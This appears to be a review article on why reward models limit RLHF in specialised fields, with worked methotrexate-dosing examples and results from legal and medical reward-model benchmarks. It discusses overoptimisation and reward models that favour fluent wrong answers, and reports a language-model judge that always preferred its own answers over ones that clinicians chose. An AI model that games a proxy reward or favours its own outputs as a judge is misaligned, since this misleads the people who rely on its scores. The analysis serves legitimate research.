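# Reward-model quality as a bottleneck for reinforcement learning from human feedback in specialised domains

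## What does a reward model do in training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards qualities that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule. Researchers first applied it mostly to control problems, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

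The language model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output. The *reward model* is a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. Reinforcement learning requires a judgement on every output the policy produces during training, often over thousands of batches. People cannot judge that many outputs quickly enough, so the reward model scores them instead.

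### A clinical question with three answers

Suppose a patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks a chatbot how to take the 15 mg of methotrexate that a doctor has prescribed. Methotrexate suppresses the immune system, and patients with this illness take the tablets once a week, on the same day each week, as Medsafe (2025), New Zealand's medicines regulator, reminds prescribers. The policy might produce any of these:

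1. A correct answer: 15 mg once a week, always on the same day, with the signs of toxicity to watch for and advice to seek help at once if they appear.
2. A vague but harmless answer: follow the label, and ask a pharmacist if anything is unclear.
3. A fluent answer with a wrong dose. It matches the correct one in length, tone and detail, except that it has "once a day" where the other has "once a week".

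The third answer could kill a patient. *Methotrexate for autoimmune diseases* (MHRA, 2020), a letter to health professionals that drug makers agreed with the European and British regulators, reported deaths among patients who took the weekly drug daily. In the case report *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error*, a patient took 15 mg, an ordinary weekly dose, every day for five days and developed mouth inflammation and blistering skin.

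Chatbots do write answers of the third kind. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports how six free chatbots answered three antibiotic-dosing questions about patients with kidney failure between July and September 2025. On average, 63% of the recommendations agreed with the literature, and only 37% of the responses acknowledged any uncertainty. One response correctly calculated a 10 kg child's drug clearance but recommended 320–400 mg a day, where the literature supports 800–1,200 mg. These questions were much harder than the one about methotrexate, and the chatbots are now more than a year old, but the failure takes the same form, a wrong number in competent prose.

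### From preference pairs to scores

People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. This is a reason to collect preferences instead of asking experts to write ideal answers. Their running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The annotator preferred the second answer. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer together form one *preference pair*.

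To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of output y for prompt x, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that each will be favoured in 50% of judgements. If the correct methotrexate answer scores 2 and the vague one scores 1, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the correct answer. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the gap, so a score has no meaning on its own.

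Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing its last layer with one that returns a single number. They then adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability above. This quantity, the loss, is 0.31 for a pair in which the preferred output leads by 1 and 1.31 for a pair in which it trails by 1, so the pairs that the reward model ranks the wrong way round change its parameters most. The label records only which output won, so nothing in the formula marks "once a day" as the reason for a rejection.

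### Training the policy on the scores

With the reward model fixed, the policy generates outputs for a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring outputs more probable. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws several outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each output's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the three methotrexate answers form a group, with scores of 2 for the correct one, 1 for the vague one and 0 for the wrong dose. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 0.82, so the correct answer gets +1.22, the vague answer 0 and the wrong dose −1.22. The update then makes the correct answer more probable and the wrong dose less probable.

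Left to itself, this process can carry the policy a long way from where it started and into regions where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance. The full objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's outputs, π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) for each output and averages over the outputs that the current policy produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours outputs that the old one almost never wrote.

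The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalises divergence from the starting policy. Say the starting policy gives the correct, vague and wrong-dose answers with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and training could shift these to 60%, 30% and 10%. The average score would rise from 1.1 to 1.5, a gain of 0.4, at a divergence of about 0.19. The gain outweighs the penalty as long as β is below roughly 2. With a higher β, the starting policy would be better than the shifted one under the training objective, even though the reward model has ranked all three answers correctly. A low β allows more improvement but also more *overoptimisation*, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

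Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy generates n outputs for a prompt and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. Other methods do not use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, for example, fits the policy to the preference pairs in one stage.

### The forms a reward takes

The classic reward model is fitted to preference pairs, and developers still use this kind where no program can check the answer. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, the reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model that anyone can download. The developers took their prompts from a public preference dataset but did not train on its human labels, so every judgement of quality in that stage came from a model that another team had trained.

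A general language model, used as a *judge*, can do the same job. The developer gives it instructions, a prompt and one or more outputs, and asks for a verdict. Lambert reproduces an early and influential set of instructions to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth and to disregard the length and order of the answers. This method requires no preference data, but the judge is limited to the subject knowledge it already has.

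A *rubric* breaks the verdict into a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a language model, the *verifier*, decides whether an output meets each one. One prompt for generating science rubrics, also in Lambert's book, specifies 7 to 20 criteria, with weights of 1 to 5 for merits and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. For the methotrexate question, a short rubric might give 5 points for stating the weekly schedule, 3 for naming signs of toxicity and 2 for clear language. The correct answer earns all 10. The vague answer earns 2 for clarity, and the answer with the wrong dose earns 5 for clarity and naming signs of toxicity. Although the verifier judges every criterion correctly, the weights put the dangerous answer ahead of the harmless one, and would do so even with a deduction of 2 for recommending daily use.

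In translation, the usual reward is a *learned quality metric*, a model trained on human ratings of translations. When the metric scores a translation without comparing it to a reference translation, the task is called *quality estimation*.

Here, "reward model" covers all of these. It excludes what *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) classes as rule-based rewards, such as a program that checks a sum or runs code against tests. Rule-based rewards work well where an answer is either right or wrong and a program can check it.

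### Proxy reward, gold reward and ranking accuracy

Training maximises the *proxy reward*, the score that the reward model returns, but developers want to maximise the *gold reward*, the real quality of the output. Nobody can observe the gold reward directly, so experimenters use a substitute, such as a panel of experts or a much stronger model.

The usual measure of agreement between a reward model and the gold reward is *ranking accuracy*, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the expected share of output pairs that both put in the same order. In the methotrexate example, the gold reward ranks the correct answer first, the vague one second and the one with the wrong dose last. The short rubric above also ranks the correct answer first but reverses the other two, so its ranking accuracy is two thirds.

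That figure gives every pair equal weight, so an error that would annoy a patient counts as much as one that would poison them. It also depends on which pairs the testers chose, and Razin and colleagues warn that a benchmark's outputs may be quite different from those the policy produces during training. Finally, it ignores the distance between scores, and therefore the *reward variance*, which is the spread of proxy reward across the policy's likely outputs.

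### What makes a domain specialised

Medicine, law, translation and radiology all have a shortage of people who can judge the outputs a reward model scores. The tasks in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a human-verified benchmark for legal reward models, are mainly Chinese. Good legal labels require annotators who know both the language and the legal system, and such people are hard to recruit for several jurisdictions at once.

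Experts' time is also expensive. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training became the template for RLHF, used a reward model trained on about 33,000 prompts, with people ranking four to nine outputs for each. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment firm Vanguard planned around roughly 100 expert-graded examples. They had the experts explain each grade, condensed the explanations into a rubric and had a language model apply it during training. Even a few reliable labels can require a group of experts. To settle the right answers to their three dosing questions, Hambrick and colleagues had kidney specialists, pharmacologists, intensive-care doctors and pharmacists review the literature independently and then discuss each case together.

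The errors are often small but have serious effects. Anyone can check who is president of South Africa, but a lay annotator comparing two equally polished answers has no particular reason to question a one-word difference such as "once a week" versus "once a day".

### What it would mean for the reward model to be the bottleneck

A developer could improve several parts of a training set-up: the starting model, the preference data, the prompts, the algorithm and the reward model. The reward model is the *bottleneck* if improving it, with all else fixed, would improve the outputs more than improving any other part. A reward model can be flawed without being the bottleneck. For example, if the correct dosing answer is "once a week" and the starting policy never writes it, even a perfect reward model has no correct answer to reinforce, and training the policy on pharmacology would help more.

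Bansal and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite search queries, changing the reward while keeping the policy, optimiser and training budget the same. Replacing a pass-or-fail reward with a graded one, which combined retrieval results with the expert rubric, improved the standard measures of search quality by up to 6% and 6.7%. The original reward was therefore limiting the system, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was the main limit, because using a larger starting model might have helped more. Although they had finance in mind, they ran the experiment on Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge queries.

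The other half requires improving each part in turn and comparing the gains. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports such a comparison for general-purpose assistants. Preference data mattered most, followed by the choice of algorithm, the quality of the reward model, and the training prompts. Larger reward models helped considerably with mathematics but only marginally elsewhere. This ranking is evidence against the reward model being the bottleneck, but weaker evidence than it first appears, because preference data in RLHF affects the policy through the reward model. Part of the gain attributed to better data therefore comes from a reward model trained on better examples.

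## Why do reward models miss distinctions that experts see?

Many of a reward model's errors on expert material come from its preference labels. Collecting more labels of the same kind corrects for random errors, but it does not help when most annotators make the same mistake, when the data contain no pairs that isolate the point an expert would notice, or when annotators answer a different question from the one that matters.

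### Random mistakes

Take the methotrexate question again, and suppose that careful judges would choose the correct answer over the one with the wrong dose in 90% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If the annotators are tired and a random 20% of their labels come out the wrong way round, the correct answer keeps 80% of its wins and picks up 20% of its losses:

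0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

A reward model fitted to these labels learns a gap of ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, which is less than half the true gap. It still ranks the two answers correctly, because flipping a random share ε of the labels turns a true preference p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which stays on the same side of 50% as p for any ε below one half.

When some votes are flipped, more labels are needed to identify the better answer reliably. With five votes on the pair, the majority picks the wrong dose less than 1% of the time if no votes flip, and 11% if a fifth of them do. Twenty-five noisy votes reduce that to about 0.5%. Few developers would pay for 25 votes on one pair. A large dataset has much the same effect, because a reward model also learns from similar pairs, but a specialised dataset of a few hundred pairs may include only two or three about weekly dosing.

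Experts' labels are noisy too. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that reviewers agreed with each other on 61% of comparisons. If all reviewers err independently and equally often, each one agrees with the consensus about 73% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would match only 73% of individual labels. Reward models trained on scientists' preferences matched 62–69% of them, depending on the field and whether the scientists were judging novelty, feasibility or probability. Under the same assumption, these models matched the consensus in roughly three quarters to nine tenths of cases. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in taste, which no amount of data would remove.

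### Mistakes that most annotators share

Now suppose that the answer with the wrong dose also reads a little better, because "once a day, with breakfast" makes a tidy routine. Of the annotators, 30% know the drug, spot the error and always choose the correct answer. The other 70% go by fluency and choose the wrong answer 80% of the time. The correct answer then wins

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

of the comparisons, and the fitted score gap is ln(0.44/0.56), or −0.24. The reward model now scores the dangerous answer higher.

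More labels from the same annotators only make this result more certain. Majority voting, a common remedy for noise, makes the problem worse: the correct answer wins 44% of single votes, 39% of five-vote majorities and about 27% of 25-vote majorities. Using more annotators who can spot the error works much better. With these numbers, most votes go to the correct answer once more than 37.5% of annotators can spot the error, so raising that share from 30% to 40% increases the correct answer's share of the votes from 44% to 52%.

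Real annotators differ widely in reliability. In a public dataset used in *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev et al., 2026), 4,048 crowd workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, and their agreement with the reference labels ranged from 9% to 100%. The REALM training method estimates each annotator's reliability during training and treats the unreliable part of their labels as random guessing. On three datasets with annotators of mixed quality, it beat the best alternative by 2.9 points on average, though the models were classifiers, not reward models. The gains persisted when simulated annotators made systematic errors, but each of those annotators erred in a different way. Fluency biases most lay readers in the same direction, so a method that infers reliability from patterns of agreement could treat the informed minority as unreliable.

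Length can sway lay annotators even when the longer answer contains major factual errors. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions and include errors in some of the answers, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to cope with stress. Crowd workers rated 100-word answers with several major factual errors above correct 50-word ones, with Elo scores of 1025 and 970. Twenty "experts" preferred the short correct answers, by 1029 to 892. These experts held master's degrees from English-speaking countries but were not selected for knowledge of the topics. They also judged only 200 comparisons, so the difference may reflect care more than expertise.

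In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowd workers and two screened experts. On the 2,885 items where both pairs agreed internally, the experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats this rate as a lower bound because unanimous items tend to be easier. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of all items, so hiring experts does not by itself produce clean labels. The dataset also has no verified answers to show which group was right.

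Most of this disagreement disappears when labels are averaged. Experts and crowd workers ranked the dataset's six language models in the same order, although Jha estimates an 86% chance of at least one change in a ranking of ten. A reward model benefits less from this averaging because it trains on the individual labels. Jha expects it to learn the crowd's view wherever the crowd consistently differs from experts on some type of answer, but did not train a reward model to test this.

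Language-model judges may not reflect the experts' views either. All three judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because the judges' own training relied on crowd preferences, though Jha could not check this.

### Pairs that the data leave out

A reward model can fit its training labels perfectly and still learn the wrong rule. Suppose that in each training pair the better answer is both more accurate and longer, and that annotators choose it 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2. A reward model that gives 2 points for accuracy and none for length fits these labels perfectly, but so does one that gives 2 points for length and none for accuracy. Given a short correct answer and a long wrong one, the accuracy-based model predicts that 88% of judges will choose the correct answer, while the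 length-based model predicts 12%. More training pairs of the same kind would not show which model is right. That requires pairs in which accuracy and length vary separately, such as two answers of equal length of which only one is correct, or a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on pairs of answers, one correct and one with a subtle error. GPT-4o wrote both answers for most pairs, and the researchers produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the statement false, but the score fell only to 4.47. A longer version of the false statement scored 4.66.

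The best reward model of the time ranked 89.0% of pairs correctly when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and 74.7% when the styles matched. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy fell to 46.6%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. On these hard comparisons in mathematics and code, accuracy was around 30%, so the style was misleading the model.

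Better data has since solved part of the problem. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, blamed the problem on preference datasets that were narrow, labelled by machines or poorly checked. They combined human and AI checking to select 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. Their smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 74.4% on RM-Bench overall, compared with 67.6% for the team's earlier 27-billion-parameter model. The two also used different base models, so the data may not explain the whole gain.

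A reward model can score well overall and still be misled by style. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model that scores 78.7% on RM-Bench overall. On the benchmark's hard comparisons it scored 60%, the best of the five, while the worst scored 45%. They also collected real user comparisons in which style pointed away from the human choice. On these, the Skywork model was right 23% of the time, and the five ranged from 20% to 51%. Adjusting only the final layer, which converts the internal representation into a score, raised average accuracy on the hard RM-Bench comparisons from 52.5% to 60.8%. The models therefore already contained some of the necessary information, but their training had given it too little weight.

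Adding a few pairs that contradict the shortcut may not be enough. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 subsets of a preference dataset, with each pair appearing in 20 of them. They compared how well the models ranked each pair when they had seen it in training and when they had not, and repeated this on a second dataset. On unseen pairs, the models relied heavily on simple cues such as length and whether the answer complied with the request. The models tended to memorise pairs that broke these patterns.

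Much of the memorisation was wasted on pairs in which users strongly preferred one answer, although these should have been the easiest to get right from a general rule. On PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president, the strongest influence on performance was which of 21 language models had written each answer. These findings are statistical associations in reward models of about a billion parameters, though a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions. They suggest that a reward model trained on a small expert dataset could memorise a dozen cases in which a terse correct answer beats a fluent wrong one, and still misjudge the next such case.

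Training data also rarely test whether an answer fits its question, because nearly every answer in them is an attempt at the question asked. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, examined this with mathematics reward models. They used best-of-n sampling, with eight solutions to each problem from a small language model, and measured accuracy over four benchmarks:

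| What the reward model received | Accuracy of the chosen solutions |
|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution per problem | 24.8% |
| Solution with its own question | 35.2% |
| Solution with no question | 32.2% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 24.0% |

The reward model kept about 70% of its benefit when it was not given the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions more on coherence than on whether they solve the problem.

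Their last condition narrows that conclusion, because a mismatched question eliminated the benefit, so the reward model did use the question when it had one. A worked solution also tends to repeat the figures in the problem, so deleting the question may remove little information. Still, a coherent solution can evidently score well without a question to check it against. The experiment covered only mathematics, but a parallel in medicine would be an answer that gives the correct adult dose when the question was about a child.

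General-purpose reward models have a related problem when the request changes. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark whose prompts call for different kinds of answer, the best of 24 models ranked only 70% of pairs correctly.

### The question that annotators answer

Even when the annotators are experts and the pairs are well chosen, asking which answer is better compresses correctness, safety, clarity and tone into a single choice. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models on pairwise choices from a public dataset by Anthropic. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all ten scored below 0.74 at separating preferred from rejected answers. Adding explicit measures of length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt raised the best result to 0.84. The annotators' choices therefore depended on several qualities that the single label did not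 identify.

Safety matters most in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians prefer safer answers. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 language models, without knowing which model had written which answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, where −1 or below meant a clinically meaningful failure. For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers could compare a clinician's choice with the same clinician's ratings of both answers. Depending on the criterion, between about 3,800 and almost all of these comparisons had ratings.

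| Criterion | Chosen answer rated worse | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

Clinicians seldom chose the answer they considered less safe. When they rated one answer more harmless, they chose it 93% of the time, and when they rated one more accurate, they chose it 97% of the time. Ties in harmlessness are the larger problem, because the preference label still marks one answer as better and a reward model trained on it learns to separate the two by something other than harmlessness. Clinicians considered both answers equally harmless in 42% of comparisons, and in 19.8% the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria.

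To find out what else influenced the choices, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict them from different sets of features. They measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features add nothing and 1 when prediction is perfect. The safety features (accuracy and harmlessness) reached 0.551, and the surface features (length, clarity and completeness) reached 0.588. Whether an answer refused or told the patient to seek care explained almost nothing, so clinicians were not simply penalising cautious answers. All the features combined reached 0.731, far less than the sum of the separate figures, which means that the safety and surface features overlap heavily. Completeness is also hard to class as a surface feature, because a methotrexate answer that omits the signs of toxicity is both less complete and less safe.

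The true rate at which clinicians choose the less safe answer may also be higher than the study's 2–4%, because the same clinician supplied both the choice and the ratings. A dosing error the clinician overlooked would affect neither, and a general liking for one answer could raise all its ratings.

The comparison between whole models is weaker evidence because the models did not all answer the same questions, and only some of them had to interpret images such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, against 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On ECG questions, 86.9% of answers failed on accuracy. At that rate, roughly three pairs in four would contain two inaccurate answers, and a preference label would still rank one above the other.

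Elhassan and colleagues argue that collecting more votes would make the ranking more certain but would not make it a ranking of safety. Their correction reverses a preference label when the clinician rated the losing answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This changes the order of the models, but it applies only to contradictions and leaves the far more numerous ties unchanged.

In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 357 clinicians asked their own questions and recorded 1,571 preferences between answers from 12 language models. The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. This does not necessarily contradict the findings above, because length had no reliable effect once the analysis accounted for formatting and for which model had written each answer. Bold text made an answer more likely to win, and lists made it less likely. Correcting for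 all the style features barely changed the models' ratings, which had a correlation of 0.96 with the uncorrected ones.

The two studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues counted characters, headings, lists, citations and pieces of bold text, whereas the surface features in the other study included clinicians' judgements of clarity and completeness. The MultiPref data also showed that a stable ranking of models reveals little about individual labels. MedArena did not check whether the preferred answers were correct. About a third of the 153 written reasons for preferences mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy.

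The clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair. Two answers of typical length total around 1,300 words, which would take more than five minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Most of the clinicians must have skimmed, and a skimming reader can easily miss a "once a day" that should be "once a week". Asking about the dose itself would at least direct the clinician's attention to it.

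## How accurate are reward models on expert material?

Researchers have tested reward models against expert judgements in law and medicine. *LegalRewardBench* consists of pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of answers about medical images, and *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of recommendations for hospital patients. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the wrong steps in a chain of medical reasoning.

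| Material | Who judged it | Size | Guessing | Typical score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese legal tasks | Annotators with legal expertise, checking automatic scores | 1,331 pairs | 50% | 69% | 87% |
| Medical images | Three general practitioners | 1,026 pairs | 50% | 56% | 69% |
| Advice on spine patients | Two orthopaedic surgeons | 79 pairs | 50% | 60% | 78% |
| Advice on obesity patients | Two family doctors | 136 pairs | 50% | 84% | 86% |
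| Steps in medical reasoning | Physicians, checking inserted errors | 113,910 steps | about 49 | 61 | 75, or 87 after training on similar errors |

The typical scores are medians. The median for law covers nine trained reward models, while the other medians cover mostly language models prompted to act as judges.

### Law

The legal pairs cover five kinds of work: recalling rules, extracting information from documents, analysing facts and evidence, predicting decisions, and drafting. About 30 language models wrote the answers. Annotators wrote rubrics from reference answers, and either fixed rules or a language model scored the answers against these rubrics. The developers chose pairs with clearly different scores, had an annotator check each pair, and kept only those where the annotator agreed with the automatic ranking.

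On *LegalRewardBench*, Claude Opus 4.7, prompted as a judge, ranked 86.9% of the pairs correctly, the best result in the test. The two best trained reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, reached about 78%, although trained reward models can be among the leaders on general benchmarks such as RewardBench 2. The paper suggests that good legal preference data may be scarce and that general preferences may hardly transfer to law.

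Their own results point to a different explanation, because the trained reward models were much smaller than the leading judges. Three of them belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and the benchmark also includes the general model behind each one:

| Underlying model | Prompted as a judge | Trained on general preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 56.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 67.4% | 70.9% |
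| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 75.7% | 78.1% |

Training on general preferences improved legal judgement in all three cases. The frontier models probably lead because they are larger and know more law. The test included no trained reward model of that size, so it cannot show whether one would outperform them.

Extraction and drafting were the hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.8% on legal knowledge but 81.4% on extraction and 82.7% on drafting. Specialising a model in law did not help with these tasks. LegalOne-8B, a language model built for legal reasoning, beat the general model Qwen3-8B on knowledge by 83.5% to 76.5%, but scored 54.8% on drafting, against 70.6% for Qwen3-8B. Its overall score was a point lower than Qwen3-8B's.

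### Training a legal reward model

The same team also trained legal reward models. They collected about 39,000 preference pairs, mostly from judicial exam questions. Two language models wrote six answers to each question, GPT-5.2 scored them against a reference answer, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair.

The benefit of training on 39,000 legal pairs depended on the starting model and on whether it was trained to write out a verdict or return a single number. Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% with prompting alone, 79.0% after training to write out a verdict, and 73.0% after training to return a single number. The general Skywork reward model, which has the same base and also returns a single number, scored 78.1%, so a large set of general preferences helped more here than the legal pairs. The older and weaker Qwen2.5-7B improved with both kinds of training, from 65.8% to 70.8%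 with written verdicts and 72.6% with a single number.

The version of Qwen3-8B that wrote verdicts improved on every kind of task except legal knowledge, where it fell from 76.5% to 74.5%. It seems to have become better at comparing answers without learning more law.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain on a different benchmark, also called LegalRewardBench. Training raised the accuracy of Ministral-8B, a general language model, from 59.3% to 84.9%. The task is to judge whether a response keeps to the supplied passages on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and declines to answer when they are insufficient. A language model labelled the 1,220 pairs using questions and reference answers written by experts, but no lawyer checked the labels.

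Legal content explains little of that rise. Training on the original legal pairs alone gave 61.9%, and training on general pairs that tested similar skills gave 67.6%. The large improvement came after Franzone and colleagues rewrote answers so that length no longer indicated which one was better. The same kind of shortcut misleads general reward models. The starting point was also low because Ministral-8B had no training as a reward model, and the researchers measured only the probability it assigned to each answer.

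The model's improvement from training partly carried over to American law. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it had answered "yes" to almost everything. On bar exam questions, accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 60.7%, a difference within the margin of error.

### Medical images and hospital advice

Ding and colleagues had general practitioners with four to five years' experience compare answers on six criteria, including accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness. OpenAI's o1 agreed with them most often, at 68.9%, compared with 52.1% for GPT-4o and between 51% and 58% for the five medical models. With about a thousand pairs, sampling error alone is around three points either way, so the lowest scores are hard to distinguish from guessing.

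All the models in this test date from 2023 to 2025, and current frontier models may do much better. The comparison between medical and general models is more likely to hold, because those models date from the same period. LLaVA-Med, a medical adaptation of the general model LLaVA, scored 54.8%, and a general LLaVA of the same size scored 54.4%. Ding and colleagues also trained a general 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger model's responses to 10,000 difficult questions, which raised its score from 52.2% to 57.5%. The larger model scored only 65.3%, and the training used no clinicians' verdicts.

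In the study of hospital advice, clinicians compared answers from the researchers' own model, CLR-voyance-8B, with answers from GPT-5 and two smaller models, without knowing which model had written which answer. Nagar and colleagues then asked five language models to judge the same pairs, and scored these judges only on pairs where both clinicians had chosen the same winner.

No judge was best in both specialties. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, scored highest on spine patients (78.4%), while Qwen3-32B, a general model, scored highest on obesity patients (85.7%), less than a point ahead of MedGemma.

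The spine result is hard to interpret because the surgeons' unanimous verdicts favoured the longer answer 98.7% of the time. A rule that always chose the longer answer would have beaten the best judge by 20 points. On obesity patients, the same rule would have scored 77.9%, and three of the five judges clearly beat it. The surgeons may have had good reasons to want long answers, since feedback from their group described missing something as negligence. But they decided quickly, with median times of 13 and 19 seconds, although CLR-voyance-8B's answers typically ran to about 8,300 characters.

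GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians least in both specialties. On spine pairs that compared its own answer with CLR-voyance-8B's, it always chose its own, while the surgeons' unanimous verdicts all favoured CLR-voyance-8B. Nagar and colleagues attribute this to language models' known tendency to prefer their own writing. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B, from a different developer, agreed with the surgeons on only 9% of these pairs.

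Judges can also favour whichever answer comes first. The researchers randomised the order, so an unbiased judge should choose the first answer about half the time. Four of the judges chose it in 49–58% of cases. GPT-4.1-mini chose it in 64% of spine cases and 67% of obesity cases, which may have lowered its accuracy. Position explains little of the other judges' disagreement with the clinicians.

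### Errors in single steps of reasoning

Zheng and colleagues tested which mistakes reward models overlook, which comparing whole answers does not reveal. They took correct chains of reasoning for 6,500 medical questions and had language models insert errors of 14 types into a copy of each. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the material. Models then had to mark every step as right or wrong.

The main score is the average of two F1 values, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. F1 is high only when a model finds most of the steps it is looking for and raises few false alarms. A model that marks every step correct scores 38.5, and one that flips a coin would score about 49.

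GPT-5.4 was the best prompted judge, at 75.4. Med-PRM-Reward, an existing medical reward model for reasoning steps, scored only 56.1 because it often marked correct steps as wrong. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 57.5 when prompted. After training on another 6,870 questions from the same project, it scored 86.6, higher than every frontier judge in this test.

Part of its lead may come from learning what these particular errors look like, because the same procedure produced the training and test errors. But some of the skill was more general, since the training also raised Qwen3-8B's score on ProcessBench, a test of mathematical reasoning, from 10.8 to 55.3 without including any labelled mathematical steps.

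The trained model noticed some types of error far more often than others:

| Inserted error | Share of these steps detected |
|---|---|
| Altered number | 97.5% |
| Alternative solutions dismissed | 96.8% |
| Misleading distractor added | 95.5% |
| Safety check removed | 68.8% |
| Medical fact replaced | 67.2% |
| Necessary earlier step deleted | 53.4% |

Two of the three errors it missed most are omissions, which leave no false statement to detect. The third is a replaced fact, which a model can detect only if it has learned the correct one. An altered number may be easier to catch because it often conflicts with figures elsewhere in the case. The wrong methotrexate schedule is more like a replaced fact, since the patient's question includes no dosing frequency that would conflict with it.

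Including training examples with missing safety checks raised the model's detection of that error by 20 points, compared with a training set of the same size without them. Doing the same for deleted steps raised detection by 7 points. Both changes also led to slightly more false alarms on correct chains.

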